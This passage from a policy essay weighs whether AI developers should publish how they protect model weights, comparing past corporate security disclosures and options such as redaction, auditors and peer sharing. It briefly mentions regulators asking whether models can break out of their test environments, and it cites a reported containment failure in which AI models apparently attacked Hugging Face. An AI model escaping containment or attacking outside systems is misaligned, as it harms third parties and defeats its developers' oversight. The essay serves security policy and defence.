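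OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given documents to the European Commission's AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarized in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Among other things, the office asked whether the companies run models in environments the models can't break out of. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was assessing the replies by December and could open formal investigations that month or in January, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. It isn't clear that the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing.

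### Does the precedent hold?

Nobody has traced an attack to what Microsoft, Apple, Google or Netflix published earlier about their security. This suggests an argument that AI developers can publish too, because the reasons for that record also apply to them.

The premise about the past is true, but six known attacks are too few to show that publication is harmless. Most of the dispute is about whether the same reasons apply. Swire's model can be used to compare the cases by how easily attackers can practice, what they learn and share, how quickly the owner can change the defense, and who else benefits.

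| Published design | Can attackers practice unseen? | What they learn and share | How fast the owner can change it | Who else benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's SDL | Yes, on a copy of Windows | Much, and exploits spread widely | Slowly, because customers must install fixes | Other software makers |
| Apple's guide | Yes, on their own phones | Much, though the best exploits stay secret for years | Software in weeks, chips only in new models | Customers and researchers |
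| Google's BeyondCorp | No, each attempt reaches Google | Little from each attempt | Rules in minutes, the proxy slowly | Companies able to build it |
| Netflix's tools | Yes, on their own installation | Much, since the code is public | Netflix quickly, other users at their own pace | Other Amazon customers |
| AI developers' protection of weights | Mostly no | Little from each attempt, but states can collect it for years | Rules quickly, data centers over years | Smaller developers |

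AI developers look most like Google. An intruder can't practice on a copy of Anthropic's network at home, so they can learn something from a published description that they would otherwise have to risk getting caught to find out. The clean record of the other three companies is weak evidence about such a system, so Google's BeyondCorp is the only close precedent.

Part of the explanation for the earlier companies' clean record also applies to AI developers. Both groups mostly left out keys, alarm thresholds and lists of exceptions. Intruders also had easier ways in, such as a forgotten test account or a persuasive phone call. The contractors who got an Anthropic key didn't need to understand Anthropic's limits on outgoing data. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023 after the company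 had shared it with outside researchers, so nobody had to defeat Meta's defenses.

This explanation gets weaker as security improves. If a developer closes the forgotten accounts, trains its staff and locks down its suppliers, an intruder has to go through the defenses the developer designed, so knowing the design becomes more useful. A company at SL2 probably loses little by publishing its architecture, because few of its attackers would bother to read it. A company at SL4 has to consider state agencies that could spend a year studying it.

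A developer also can't recall stolen weights, whereas Microsoft could replace its stolen signing key and Apple could fix iMessage. The same small increase in risk therefore has a much higher expected cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that publishing raises the yearly chance of theft by a tenth of a percentage point. If the theft would do $10 billion of damage, the expected cost is $10 million a year, compared with $10,000 for a flaw that costs $10 million to clean up. The fact that nothing bad happened to Netflix is therefore a poor argument for AI developers to publish. Publication could still reduce the overall risk if readers' corrections lowered the chance of theft by more than the description raised it, but there is no public example of such a correction to an AI developer's internal defenses.

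Stolen weights lose value over time as freely downloadable models catch up. According to rud.is, some already match Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. If that is right, a theft of Mythos 5 would mainly be a commercial loss. Theft is most dangerous in the months when a model can do something that no freely downloadable model can.

States are the most worrying thieves, but they weaken the case for publication less than one might expect. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. If so, the agencies best able to use a description of the defenses may already have a better one. But Storm-0558 apparently had to search Microsoft's network for such information, so even a capable state doesn't always have it. A developer that isn't sure whether it has been penetrated shouldn't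 publish a detailed description of its defenses on the assumption that it has.

Publishing a security detail is easier to justify if the developer can change it quickly afterward. A list of approved addresses becomes useless to a thief soon after the developer changes it, but the layout of a data center stays useful for years. Google could change its access rules quickly, but OpenAI needed weeks in 2026 to isolate its research systems properly, and still had work on hold when it wrote about them.

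Smaller developers benefit most from published security accounts they can copy. A startup with 30 employees can learn from OpenAI and Anthropic to require two people to approve access to weights, block outgoing traffic by default and make permissions expire. It doesn't need to know Anthropic's transfer limit, since its own models and network are different. Anthropic also learned from others. It says that many of its controls follow other organizations' practices, and it cites NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, which cites Microsoft's SDL. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying after the attack on his company that AI safety "won’t be solved by any single company working in secret". Delangue runs a business built on sharing models, but he was also speaking after another company's containment failure had led to an attack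 on his own.

AI also makes secrecy less useful, as brutecat's work on Google's interfaces showed. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) writes that attackers using AI work faster, on more targets and with fewer resources. If AI can map a network in one night once it gets inside, keeping the network's design secret delays an intruder by one night. That delay still helps if defenders detect the intruder within an hour. Secrecy also loses less of its value when attackers have to break into a network before they can map it.

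Together, the earlier cases support publishing the structure of the defenses and the process for maintaining them. None of the four companies published anything comparable to loose thresholds, current exceptions or the location of the weights, so the cases don't support publishing those.

### Everyone, some people or only auditors

Publishing the defenses in full would gain little over publishing a redacted version. Openness helped with iMessage and PCC because researchers could test what they read. Outsiders can't test a transfer limit inside Anthropic's network without breaking in, so publishing the exact number would mostly help thieves. Outsiders would benefit from being able to judge whether the limit was strict enough, though an auditor could do that too.

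Redacted publications still give smaller developers most of what they need, but readers can't tell whether a redaction hides an alarm threshold or an embarrassing failure. Anthropic's practice of asking reviewers to comment on the redactions is a good remedy, provided that the reviewers can publish their objections and the company doesn't choose only friendly reviewers. SB 53's requirement to describe and justify each redaction also helps.

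Unlike readers, auditors can check whether the description is true. An auditor could have asked OpenAI in early 2026 which tasks were exempt from the rule on outgoing traffic. But the company pays the auditor and usually sets the scope, and other developers learn nothing from an audit they cannot see. Each reviewer with the full text is also another target for attackers. If ten firms hold it and each has a 1% chance of losing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is almost 10%.

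Sharing only with peers works well for news of attacks. If OpenAI notices a new way of smuggling data out, Anthropic and Google need to know that day, including details that would be dangerous to publish. The leading developers can already share this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. But companies outside the group don't get this information, and peers have little reason to criticize each other in public.

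Developers can also give these accounts privately to governments, but this has critics too. In September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected that the US government was reviewing advanced models under a framework it hadn't published. The letter asked for the rules to be made public, which the government could do while keeping each company's answers secret.

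These methods work better together. A developer could publish the structure of its defenses without the thresholds, give auditors the full text and access to the systems, and let them publish one page stating which RAND level the company meets and how many exceptions are open. A thief would learn very little from that page, and it would give the public two facts that none of these developers has yet disclosed.
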